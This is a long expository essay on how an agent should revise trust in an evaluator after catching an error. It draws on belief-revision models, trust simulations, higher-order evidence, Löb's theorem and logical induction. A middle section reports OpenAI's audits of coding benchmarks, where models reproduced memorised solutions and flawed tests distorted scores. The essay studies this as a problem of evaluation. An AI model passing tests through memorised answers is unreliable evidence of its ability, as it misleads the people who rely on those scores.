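| Result of checking one arithmetic verdict | Probability of a common state | Trust in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
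| Not yet checked | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| The verdict is right | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| The verdict is wrong | 0.83 | 0.07 |

A second error sharply lowers trust in the arithmetic verdicts because it is direct evidence against them. It also makes a common state more likely, which makes the geometry error stronger evidence against them too.

Two evaluators can also fail for the same reason. If both use the same library of mathematical definitions, an error in that library can lead both to accept the same false result. An agent that counted their agreement as two independent confirmations would trust both evaluators too much.

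#### Trust limited to a field

An agent can also trust a source only within a particular field, without using probabilities. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who examines a patient's throat and tells her that she has a viral infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient has good reason to believe the diagnosis but little reason to believe the claim about the jewel.

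Hunter represents trust by sorting the possible states of the world into groups. The patient trusts the doctor to tell two states apart only if they are in different groups. Here there are four states, depending on whether she is sick and whether the jewel is a diamond. One group contains the two states where she is sick, and the other contains the two where she is not. She then revises her beliefs in two steps:

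1. She widens the report to include every state that she does not trust the doctor to distinguish from one where the report is true. "Sick, and not a diamond" becomes just "sick".
2. She revises by the widened report in the standard AGM way.

If she had believed she was well and the jewel was real, she now believes she is sick and the jewel is real. If all the states were in one group, she would ignore everything the doctor said. If each state had its own group, she would accept all of it, as in ordinary AGM revision.

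This allows the repair that the agent relying on the checker could not make by deleting sentences from its base. After the geometry error, the agent can group states that differ only in geometry and keep accepting the checker's verdicts on arithmetic. It does not have to reject a whole report because part of it is outside the checker's field.

To compare sources, Hunter replaces the groups with distances. The further apart two states are for a source, the more the agent trusts that source to distinguish them. Suppose a general practitioner and a specialist disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The states with and without cancer are at distance 1 for the general practitioner and 2 for the specialist. The patient raises the distance she requires before she trusts a source to distinguish two states, until the remaining reports are consistent. She then disregards what the general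 practitioner said about the cancer and accepts the specialist's diagnosis. The distances produce separate groups in this example, but Hunter's three conditions on distances do not guarantee this, because one state can be within distance 1 of two others that are at distance 2 from each other.

Hunter leaves open how the agent learns whom to trust. His model can represent the agent's trust after the geometry error, but it doesn't determine whether arithmetic belongs in the trusted field.

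### When nobody can look up the answer

To count the 49 verdicts as confirmed, the agent needs another way of finding out the truth. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call adjusting trust in this way outcome-based updating. Their example is a pregnancy test, whose results people can eventually compare with who was pregnant. They concede that this method treats the final observation as certain, which raises the question of what justifies trusting that observation.

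Often there is no such outcome to check, as when a witness testifies once about an event that nobody else saw. The listener can then judge the witness by how well the testimony fits what she already believes, which von Sydow and colleagues call belief-based updating. If someone tells her that the Earth is flat, she may consider this very slightly more likely than before, but she will mainly trust the speaker less. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins et al., 2018) describes two Bayesian models of this process, which differ in how they define an unreliable source.

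#### Bovens and Hartmann's model

In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Let h be the listener's probability for a claim and r her probability that the source is reliable. Suppose an unreliable source says yes half the time. After the source has said yes,

P(reliable | yes) = rh / (rh + (1 − r)/2).

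If the listener's initial belief in the claim (h) is 0.2 and her initial trust in the source (r) is 0.5, her trust falls to 0.29 and her belief rises to 0.43. She revises both because she cannot tell whether she was wrong about the claim or about the source.

Suppose a second source, which she considered equally reliable, independently makes the same claim. Belief in the claim rises to 0.69, and trust in the first source recovers to 0.46. A third such source raises belief to 0.87 and trust to 0.58. Trust recovers even though the first source has said nothing further, because the listener now has more reason to think it was right. Madsen and colleagues, who compare this model with people's judgements, describe the predicted path of trust as U-shaped.

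The recovery depends on the sources being independent. If the second source only repeated what it heard from the first, its agreement should restore no trust. Madsen and colleagues therefore also study sources that share a background.

#### Olsson's model

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for every degree of reliability x, from a source that is always wrong (x = 0) to one that is always right (x = 1). The agent has a probability distribution over these values, and its average, t, measures the agent's trust. When the source asserts a claim that the agent believes to degree h, the new degree of belief is

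th / (th + (1 − t)(1 − h)).

The agent also multiplies the weight of each value x by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h), the probability of the assertion if the source's true reliability is x. It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent starts with an average trust of 0.67, using the distribution that von Sydow and colleagues use in their simulations. One assertion has these effects:

| Belief before | Belief after | Trust after |
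|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Two agents with different opinions can therefore hear the same report and change their trust in opposite directions. This can trap an agent in a false belief. Suppose the claim is true, but the agent considers it only 1% likely, and the same source asserts it three times:

1. Belief rises to 0.02, and trust falls to 0.50.
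2. Belief stays at about 0.02, and trust falls to 0.41.
3. The agent now thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so it treats the third assertion as evidence against the claim. Belief falls to 0.014.

A source can also gain trust without ever having been right. If the agent begins undecided, hearing a source make the same claim three times raises its belief in the claim from 0.50 to 0.90 and its trust in the source from 0.67 to 0.75. The first assertion makes the agent lean towards the claim, so it counts the later ones in the source's favour for agreeing with what it now believes. The calculation treats the three assertions as separate evidence, although the source may just be repeating itself.

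The checker's agent faces the same danger. It believes b only because the checker passed it, so it must not count that verdict as one the checker got right. If it did, every verdict it accepted would make the checker look more reliable.

#### What happened in the simulations

von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents that tried to find out whether a single claim was true. The claim was always true, but the agents started undecided. At each of 50 steps, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving a piece of evidence, so it received about five in a run. The evidence pointed the right way with a fixed probability, which was 0.33, 0.66, 0.80 or 0.90.

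In the experiment, some agents assumed throughout that their sources were right 66% of the time, while others updated their trust by Olsson's rule. The experiment also compared each communicating agent with an isolated copy that received the same evidence from the world but heard nothing from other agents. A communicating agent was linked to a few neighbours, and once its confidence either way passed 0.8, it had a 25% chance of telling them its view at each step. The researchers ran each combination 100 times.

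When the evidence was right 66% of the time, the communicating agents that updated their trust were closest to the truth after about 20 steps. Communicating agents with fixed trust came second, isolated agents that updated their trust third, and isolated agents with fixed trust last. Later, the communicating agents with fixed trust overtook the communicating agents that updated theirs.

The updaters fell behind because some of their groups split into two camps, one almost certain that the claim was true and the other almost certain that it was false. An agent in the wrong camp assumed that sources in the other camp were usually wrong, so their accurate reports strengthened its error. These splits were usually permanent. Updating did not always lead to a split, though. In another run, communication corrected agents that had started off in the wrong direction.

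von Sydow and colleagues expect the order eventually to reverse completely, with the isolated fixed-trust agents ending up closest to the truth. They did not run the simulation long enough to observe this. For agents with fixed trust, they have a good theoretical argument. If the evidence is right more often than not, and an agent keeps counting it in the right direction, the agent will converge on the truth however slowly it learns.

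The quality of the evidence mattered more than how the agents updated. At the highest reliability, all four kinds of agent approached the truth and no groups split. The communicating updaters did so much faster than those with fixed trust. When the evidence was right only 33% of the time, the average belief moved towards the false answer under every method. Olsson's model can represent a source that is usually wrong, but the agents failed to recognise one when they initially trusted it.

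The researchers report some disagreement among themselves about how to interpret these results. Fast learning is useful when the claim is that there is a tiger in the forest. It is less useful to an agent that has to correct an error, because once the agent has locked in a false belief, it no longer responds properly to evidence that could correct it.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, ran similar simulations with groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents. Updating trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, but it caused polarisation even among isolated agents. Communication made the polarisation worse, especially in larger groups. They counted a group as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure that it was false.

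By this measure, isolated agents with fixed trust never polarised. That result is weaker than it looks, because each agent received only about five reports in a run and needed at least eleven more on one side than on the other to become so certain. But Hahn and colleagues also measured the widest gap between agents' beliefs, and this confirmed their main results.

An agent that can find out the truth in some cases should use those cases to judge its evaluator. If it has to rely on its own beliefs instead, it also needs to ask how it formed them, which is harder when it doubts its own judgement.

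### Revising beliefs and trust together

When trust in a source changes, the agent may have to reconsider reports it received long ago. Hunter's *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* gives an example with two witnesses at a crime scene. The investigator trusts Juan but not Alma. Alma says that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan denies both. The investigator believes Juan, and then finds a crowbar in the living room.

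Hunter gives each source a number, lower for more trusted sources, and the agent trusts any source whose number is 0 or below. Juan starts at −1 and Alma at 1. Each report that agrees with an observation lowers its source's number by 2, and each report that conflicts with one raises it by 2. After the discovery, Juan is at 1 and Alma at −1. The investigator goes back to the old reports, discards Juan's and accepts Alma's. She therefore believes that someone forced the door, although the crowbar alone does not show this.

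The totals work like the checker's odds. Each confirmed verdict adds about 0.5 to the log odds that the checker is reliable, and each error subtracts about 3, so the checker's agent gives an error about six times the weight of a success. Hunter proves that his conditions allow any two positive amounts, so someone has to choose them for each case.

A strong record can protect a source here too. If Juan starts at −3, the discovery leaves him at −1, so the investigator still trusts him and believes that nobody forced the door. Hunter attributes this to Juan's reputation. But Alma is now also at −1, and the method processes trusted reports in the order they arrived, so Juan's claim about the door prevails over Alma's only because he spoke last.

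The definition of agreement is also a problem. In the formal definition, a report increases trust in its source if it is consistent with the observation, so Alma could have gained as much trust by saying that it was Tuesday. Hunter's computer program uses a stricter rule, under which the observation must imply the report. But finding a crowbar does not imply that someone forced the door, so under that rule the discovery would not increase trust in Alma.

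#### Expertise across several cases

In *Who's the Expert?*, Singleton and Booth (2022) model an agent that also has beliefs about its sources' expertise. A source is an expert on a claim if it can always tell whether the claim is true. They assume that sources are honest, so a source reports something false only when it lacks the expertise to know better. They also assume that a source's expertise is the same in every case.

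Their main example is set in a hospital:

1. A completely reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has a certain condition.
2. Dr A says that patient 2 has the condition too, and Dr B says that patient 2 does not. They cannot both be experts on it.
3. It then emerges that Dr A had earlier said that patient 1 did not have the condition. The blood test shows that this was false, so Dr A is not an expert on it.
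4. An agent that takes sources to be experts unless it knows otherwise now trusts Dr B, and believes that patient 2 does not have the condition.

The agent changes its mind about patient 2 without any new evidence about that patient, because an error about patient 1 has changed its view of the doctors. An agent that had believed Dr A would now withdraw that belief and accept the report from Dr B that it had rejected. Singleton and Booth require the agent to reach the same conclusion whatever order the four reports arrive in.

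In the same way, the agent can treat a, b and c as three cases in which the checker reports that a result is correct. When the agent learns for certain that a is false, it has to conclude that the checker is not an expert on which results are correct, and it has no reason left to believe b or c. The correction is always deep, because one certain error rules out expertise in all cases, even after 49 correct verdicts. This fits the strict reading of "sound", that a sound checker never passes anything false. Singleton and Booth leave degrees of expertise to future work.

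The agent can limit the damage by treating geometry and arithmetic as separate subjects of expertise. Under one of Singleton and Booth's methods, it would then trust each source on as many subjects as the reports allow, so the geometry error would not change its trust in arithmetic. This assumes that the two fields have no common cause of error. In the probability example, trust in arithmetic would stay at 0.90 instead of falling to 0.61, as it did with an even chance of a common state.

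Singleton and Booth also compare methods that use a fixed ranking of the possibilities with methods that adjust the ranking as reports arrive. Suppose one source says a patient is ill, another denies it, and the first then says a second patient is ill. With a fixed ranking that treats the sources alike, the agent may have no opinion about either patient. A method that adjusts the ranking by scoring each report separately can favour the first source, because two reports fit the assumption that the first source is an expert and only one fits the assumption that the second source is. The agent then believes both patients are ill.

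This lets the agent draw more conclusions, but the first source has gained trust just by making another unchecked report. Repeating a report can also change the result. The checker's agent would be wrong to count every new verdict in the checker's favour, since an unreliable checker can issue verdicts as quickly as a reliable one.

### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI has published a case in which an evaluator let errors through. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI companies used to measure how well their models write code. In each problem, the model receives a description of a fault in an open-source project and must correct the code. Hidden tests then grade the fix. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in August 2024.

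In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

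| Fault | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details of the solution that the description does not require. | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description does not mention. | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a model can fix the bug and still fail the tests.

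The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The rate can't be extended to the whole set. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so problems with such tests were especially likely to be among the 138. The audit did not measure how common such faults are among the other 362. It was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because models would usually pass those problems and OpenAI would not have selected them.

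If these had been the only faults, a fairly local correction might have been enough. OpenAI could have removed or repaired the 82 problems and kept the rest while checking more of them. Anyone who had concluded from a model's failure on one of the 82 that it could not write the code would have had to withdraw that conclusion, but the model's successes elsewhere would not have been in doubt.

The audit also found that all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems, which shows that they had seen those problems in training. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the solution word for word when given only a problem's identifier.

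OpenAI had first become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the software's developers had introduced this parameter around that time.

Faulty tests make failures hard to interpret. Prior exposure to a problem also makes a success hard to interpret, even when the test is sound. Removing the 82 faulty problems would not fix this, because the rest are also public, along with their solutions, and many companies train their models on the projects they come from. The audit did not establish how many successes were due to exposure, so it does not show how inflated the scores were. But because OpenAI could not tell which successes to discount, it had good reason to doubt the scores as a whole. It stopped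 reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. It had found some signs of exposure there too, but they were rarer, and no model had reproduced a complete original solution. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after a further audit led the company to estimate that about 30% of the test's problems were broken.

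This audit began with an automatic screening of all 731 public problems, which marked 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had the 286 reviewed in two ways. A team of AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Human engineers, five to a problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements, as before. Others had tests that were too lenient, so an incomplete solution could pass.

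Leading models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If about 30% of the problems were broken, models must have passed at least a tenth of all the problems despite their being broken. Lenient tests could account for some of these passes, and models may also have guessed requirements that the descriptions left out, but the pass rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

OpenAI's February evidence for SWE-bench Pro concerned exposure and did not show that its tests were sound. SWE-bench Pro and the earlier set both took their problems from the history of software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change rather than to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now gives this as a reason why the tests are often too strict. Because both sets drew on tests written this way, the faults in the earlier set were already a reason to audit SWE-bench Pro's tests before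 recommending it.

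## When the evaluator in doubt is the agent's own judgement

An agent that doubts its checker can still use its own judgement to work out which results came from the checker, count the checker's errors, and choose between the two repairs. Now suppose there was no separate checker. The agent accepted a, b and c after thinking each one through, and s is its belief that its own judgement is sound. Its base is the same as before, {s, s→a, s→b, s→c, d}.

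When the agent learns ¬a, it has to use the judgement that is in doubt to decide how far the correction should go. If it keeps s and treats a as an exception, it is relying on its judgement that the error was a single slip, and an agent with poor judgement could easily think the same. If it drops s and derives ¬s from s→a and ¬a, it is still relying on its judgement, both to make that derivation and to believe the counterexample in the first place.

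The agent could check how well it makes such decisions, but then it would have to judge the result of that check too. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* describes a detective whose assistant says that the evidence points to the butler. The assistant's track record might suggest that the assistant judges evidence poorly. Someone could then question the track record's accuracy, and this kind of questioning could continue indefinitely.

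An endless series of doubts need not destroy all confidence. Suppose the agent estimates that 10% of its judgements are wrong, then starts to doubt that estimate. If it thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the chance that its next judgement is right is still 90%. Doubting the estimate would lower this figure only if the agent had reason to think the estimate was too optimistic. The agent has to judge that too, and it may get it wrong if its judgement is poor.

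AGM theory cannot represent doubts of this kind, because it assumes that the agent draws every consequence of its beliefs without error. The agent can give up s, but it cannot doubt that b follows from s and s→b. Similarly, if it accepts the axioms of arithmetic, it cannot doubt that 23 × 17 = 391.

### A warning about one's own reasoning

Philosophers call evidence about whether one's reasoning is sound higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with the example of a pilot, Aisha, who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99, and she correctly concludes from them that she has enough. Then she notices that at her altitude she is at great risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed.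 Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude reach the right answer only half the time.

The warning contains no information about fuel. But suppose Aisha had no opinion before she did the calculation, and now treats her conclusion like the reading of an instrument that is right half the time. Her confidence then falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

This resembles the undercutting defeaters that Pollock and Gillies describe, such as the red light shining on an object that looks red, but it differs in three ways. Aisha has to doubt whether her gauges ever supported her conclusion, whereas someone who learns about the red light can still see that she responded sensibly to how the object looked. The red light also undermines only the belief that the object is red, while hypoxia would have cast just as much doubt on the opposite conclusion about the fuel. Finally, the warning affects only Aisha, so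 someone on the ground who reads the same gauges and maps can remain confident.

#### The case for lowering confidence

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) argues that a warning like Aisha's should lower a person's confidence. In one of his cases, a medical resident prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He should be less sure of his diagnosis until he has rechecked his thinking.

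Another case involves pure logic. A volunteer in a drug experiment drinks a coffee and is then asked, as a practice question, what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He answers with extreme confidence that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the coffee contained the drug, which makes 80% of people get almost all such puzzles wrong without noticing any impairment. His answer follows from the premises, but Christensen thinks he should become dramatically less confident in it.

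Christensen extends this to an agent who reasons perfectly. She could still receive strong but misleading evidence that someone has drugged her, and her perfect reasoning would not make it rational to ignore that evidence. He admits the drawback that she has to lower her confidence in a conclusion that logic or the evidence best supports, even though she fully understands why it does.

Aisha must not answer the warning by arguing that the gauges show she has enough fuel, that she concluded she has enough, and that she is therefore immune to hypoxia. Christensen and the philosopher Adam Elga both hold that she must set aside the reasoning the warning calls into question. Otherwise she could repeat the argument on every flight and build a perfect track record without ever checking a conclusion against the fuel left in the tank.

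Some philosophers try to respect both kinds of evidence by separating them. They think Aisha should remain confident that she has enough fuel, while also believing that her evidence probably does not support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sophie Horowitz's objection that Aisha could then build just such a track record, since she could keep using her conclusions about fuel to score her own performance.

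#### The case for ignoring the warning

Eyal Tal argues that information of this kind cannot justify any change of belief. If Aisha reasoned correctly, the warning is misleading. If she made a mistake, her original evidence already required her to correct it, so the warning is superfluous. She doesn't know which of these is true, but she knows that one of them is, and Tal thinks this knowledge is enough to keep the warning from justifying a change in her belief.

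The argument is right that a mistaken pilot already had reason to change her mind, but she has not noticed that reason, and the warning may lead her to look for it. Suppose 100 pilots in Aisha's position all ignore the warning. Each is 99% confident, but about 50 are wrong. If they instead lower their confidence to 50%, it matches how often they are right, and each has good reason to turn back or ask someone on the ground to repeat the calculation.

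In *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz traces the disagreement to the assumption that an agent always believes things exactly to the degree that its evidence supports them. 23 × 17 is 391 in every possible world, so every body of evidence supports this to degree 1. Such an agent must therefore remain certain of it, whatever anyone says about its arithmetic. Schwarz makes the same point about how strongly a set of data supports a hypothesis, since that is also the same in every possible world.

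Real people cannot meet this standard, and Schwarz thinks they should not try to. Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so the available evidence almost certainly settles it. It would still be irrational to insist that it is true without a proof. People who cannot work out everything their evidence supports should usually become less confident when they learn that they may have made a mistake.

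Schwarz then returns to an ideal agent that does not know it is ideal. If its memory is perfect but it has strong evidence that someone has tampered with that memory, it should not trust it. He therefore agrees with Christensen about such an agent, and thinks the warning is irrelevant only to an ideal agent that knows it is ideal.

In a comment on Schwarz's post, Declan Smithies prefers to distinguish two standards. By the ideal standard, Aisha should believe what her evidence supports, but by the non-ideal standard she should often set that evidence aside. He adds that people who try to meet the ideal standard are liable to end up less rational than if they had followed rules they can reliably apply. An agent deciding how far to extend a correction needs the non-ideal standard, because it cannot look up whether its reasoning was sound.

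### Whether the rule for self-doubt can itself be doubted

Suppose an agent accepts the rule that it should become less confident whenever it has evidence that its reasoning is unsound. It may then get evidence that the reasoning behind this rule was unsound. If it gives up the rule, it no longer has a reason to lower its confidence in anything, including the rule. So it accepts the rule again, and the evidence against the rule applies once more.

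The loop is easy to reproduce in Doyle's truth maintenance system. Let h be the node "my reasoning is impaired", and t the observation that the altimeter shows a dangerous height. If every conclusion should lapse when the agent's reasoning is impaired, then h belongs on the outlist of every reason, including the reason for h:

({t}, {h}, h).

If h is out, this reason applies, so h must be in. If h is in, the reason does not apply, so h has no support and must be out. So no legal labelling exists. The agent can avoid this by using the reason ({t}, {}, h) instead, which exempts its inference about the altimeter from the doubt that this inference creates.

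Elga proposes a similar exemption for the rule about higher-order evidence. He argues that an agent's most fundamental methods of forming beliefs have to recommend themselves, so evidence cannot undermine this rule the way it can undermine other beliefs. Christensen accepts that an agent can rationally doubt the rule but says that the agent should keep following it anyway. This also avoids the loop, but it leaves the agent with beliefs that it suspects are irrational.

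Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the regress and any such stopping point are both reasons to reject the whole approach. If one rule determines when the agent should set another aside, evidence can cast doubt on the first rule too. The theory then needs either infinitely many rules or one that no evidence can defeat. She asks why a theory that allows one such rule shouldn't also treat Aisha's ordinary rule for reading her gauges as immune.

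One answer is that the two rules differ in how easily an impaired person can misapply them. Aisha's fuel calculation has many steps, and hypoxia can spoil any of them. The rule "above this altitude, do not rely on your own arithmetic" only requires her to read one dial. A simple rule can still be wrong, but she has a reason to exempt this one from doubt that does not apply to the rest of her reasoning.

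### Deferring to what the evidence supports

An agent that is unsure whether it has assessed its evidence correctly can still ask what it should believe if it found out whether it had. Let P be the probabilities supported by its present evidence, and let Q be the probabilities supported by some evidence at least as good. Q may equal P. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, compares three principles that connect P and Q.

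| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | P(p \| Q(p) = t) = t | On learning that the evidence supports p to degree t, believe p to degree t. |
| New Reflection | P(p \| Q = π) = π(p \| Q = π) | On learning that π gives the probabilities the evidence supports, believe p as strongly as π does once it takes this fact into account. |
| Trust | P(p \| r ∧ Q(p \| r) ≥ t) ≥ t | If r is true, and the evidence together with r supports p at least to degree t, believe p at least to degree t. |

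Reflection, which sounds like a truism, fails when an agent is unsure what its evidence supports. Dorst imagines three engineers, Lois, Mil and Hiedi, who have the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Their confidence is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, and they know that at least one of them has responded to the evidence correctly. Mil had been inclined to agree with Lois about how the controls handle, but gave a higher figure out of respect for Hiedi.

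Suppose Mil now learns that 0.7 was what their evidence supported. By Reflection, she should stay at 0.7. But she has also learned that Hiedi was wrong, which removes her reason for going so high. In Dorst's example, her confidence should therefore fall to 0.6. Dorst uses a theorem by Dov Samet to show that the problem is general. If an agent satisfies Reflection, then either it must always be certain of an obvious falsehood, or it can never rationally be unsure what its evidence supports.

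Elga's replacement, New Reflection (*The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, 2013), lets Mil move to 0.6. Her earlier probabilities put the plane's chance of being safe at 0.7, but at 0.6 given the further information that those probabilities were the correct ones.

Dorst accepts New Reflection but thinks it permits too much. His example is a clock with no markings and one hand, which its owner has set at random to one of twelve positions. Suppose the evidence from a glimpse only narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours, all equally likely. If the hand is at 2, the evidence gives 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/3 each, and so a probability of 2/3 that the hand is at an odd number, even though 2 is even. At every position, the evidence favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even.

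New Reflection allows this case. If someone learned that the correct probabilities were 1/3 for each of 1, 2 and 3, she could infer that the hand was at 2, since only that position would give her this evidence. Both sides of the formula then give "odd" a probability of 0. Trust rules the case out. Suppose p is "the number is odd" and r is any logical truth. Before the glimpse, p has a probability of 0 given that the later evidence will support p to at least 2/3, but Trust requires that probability to be at least 2/3.

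Trust does not require Reflection. Suppose Mil originally gave a 20% chance that the correct figure was 0.5, 40% that it was 0.7, and 40% that it was 0.9, and that on learning which was correct she would move to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The weighted average of the figures she would move to is 0.7, as it should be. If she learns only that the correct figure is at least 0.7, she moves to the average of 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.75. This meets the threshold of 0.7, even though she would have moved to 0.6 on learning that the figure was exactly 0.7.

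Dorst's main argument for Trust is that it picks out the agents who can expect their evidence to make their beliefs more accurate and their decisions better. In the clock example, anyone who followed the evidence when betting on odd or even would always lose, so Dorst concludes that the description of the clock must be mistaken. His argument is weaker for anyone who, like Horowitz, accepts that evidence can sometimes be a predictably bad guide.

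New Reflection and Trust describe how Aisha should respond to what her evidence supports, but they leave out the hardest part for her, which is working out what it supports when hypoxia affects her ability to do so. If she miscalculates the probabilities and defers to the result, she may sincerely believe that she is following Trust.

### What a system of proof cannot prove about itself

An agent that reasons only by proof might try to settle the question by proving that its reasoning is sound. Suppose it uses a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. T can describe its own proofs, because a proof can be encoded as a number. Let □φ mean that T proves φ. The claim that T is sound then includes □φ→φ for every sentence φ that T can express, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true. This plays the same role as s.

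Löb's theorem limits how much of this T can prove:

If T proves □φ→φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses three standard facts about □. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves it. T proves that whenever it proves both an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion. And T proves □φ→□□φ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose T proves □φ→φ. By a technique of Gödel's for constructing sentences that refer to themselves, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ→φ.
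2. Since T proves ψ→(□ψ→φ), the first two facts show that it also proves □ψ→(□□ψ→□φ).
3. By the third fact, T proves □ψ→□□ψ. So it proves □ψ→□φ.
4. Combining this with the supposition in step 1, T proves □ψ→φ.
5. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore □ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

T can therefore prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for sentences that it proves anyway. When φ is a contradiction, ⊥, this claim becomes □⊥→⊥, which means that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own general soundness.

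This does not show that T is unsound or that the agent should stop using it. A stronger system may be able to prove that T is sound. But an agent that accepts this proof relies on the stronger system, which cannot prove its own soundness either.

#### A probabilistic substitute

An agent may still be able to judge that its own reasoning is probably right, with high probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and improves those probabilities as it runs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account of the method.

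"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities of logical sentences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A program gradually lists the theorems of some trusted theory. The market counts as a logical inductor if no trader who uses an efficient program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. If the prices kept missing some pattern that an efficient program can recognise, a trader could exploit the pattern, so a logical inductor has to learn it.

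Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish a logical inductor's belief that its future probabilities will not be too high or too low on average from trust in those probabilities. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects to have worked out by tomorrow whether φ is true, but also expects to respond by giving φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected future probability is still 0.5, although it is sure that tomorrow's probability will be completely wrong.

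Trust requires something closer to

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If the agent learns that it will later give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least p, but this rule fails for some sentences. For example, let χ be the sentence "I will later give χ a probability below p". If the agent learns that it will later give χ a probability above p, it can infer that χ is false, so it should now give χ a probability near 0.

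The theorem avoids this problem by blurring the cut-off. It replaces the exact condition "P_later(φ) is above p" with a weight W, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability crosses a narrow range around p. Writing E_now for the agent's present expectation, and 1(φ) for a quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, a logical inductor satisfies

E_now(1(φ) × W) ≳ p × E_now(W).

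Roughly, in situations where the agent will later be more than p confident of φ, it expects φ to be true at least a fraction p of the time. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall disappears in the long run.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take, that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it doesn't decide what to think about. The result also applies only to an agent that really is a logical inductor. A damaged agent can have the same confidence in its later beliefs, and Aisha would have it if she felt clear-headed. A logical inductor also never questions the program that lists the theorems, so there is one source of correction it doesn't doubt.

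### Correction at every level

Abram Demski tries to do without any such source. His series of posts *Pointing at Normativity*, begun in 2020, opens with the proposal "Learning Normativity", which uses language as its main example. Native speakers make mistakes, grammar books state only some of the rules, and people's opinions about correct usage are sometimes wrong. Children still learn to speak correctly from these sources, and may come to speak better than their teachers.

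Demski considers an AI system that learns from human feedback. If the feedback may be mistaken, the system should learn how to interpret it. But it needs some standard for judging interpretations, and that standard may be mistaken too. Learning the standard at any level requires another standard above it.

He proposes that the system should learn at all levels at once, so that no feedback or standard is final. People can comment on only a few levels, so a lesson learned at one has to carry over to others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly all of them. People should be able to correct how the system reasons as well as its answers. This must apply to the whole process, because if a separate component supervised the rest, nobody could correct that component in the same way.

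This is hard to achieve with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a system has three hypotheses with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first two rest on the same bad idea. If a person rejects the first, the system rescales the other two so that they add up to 1, and the second rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The correction has therefore made the system more confident in a hypothesis that rests on the same bad idea.

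Demski's first design used quantilizers, programs that choose at random from the best few per cent of options believed to be safe, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. Each quantilizer gets its scoring method, its safe options and its cut-off from other quantilizers, and the process repeats until another round changes nothing. People can give feedback on any of these.

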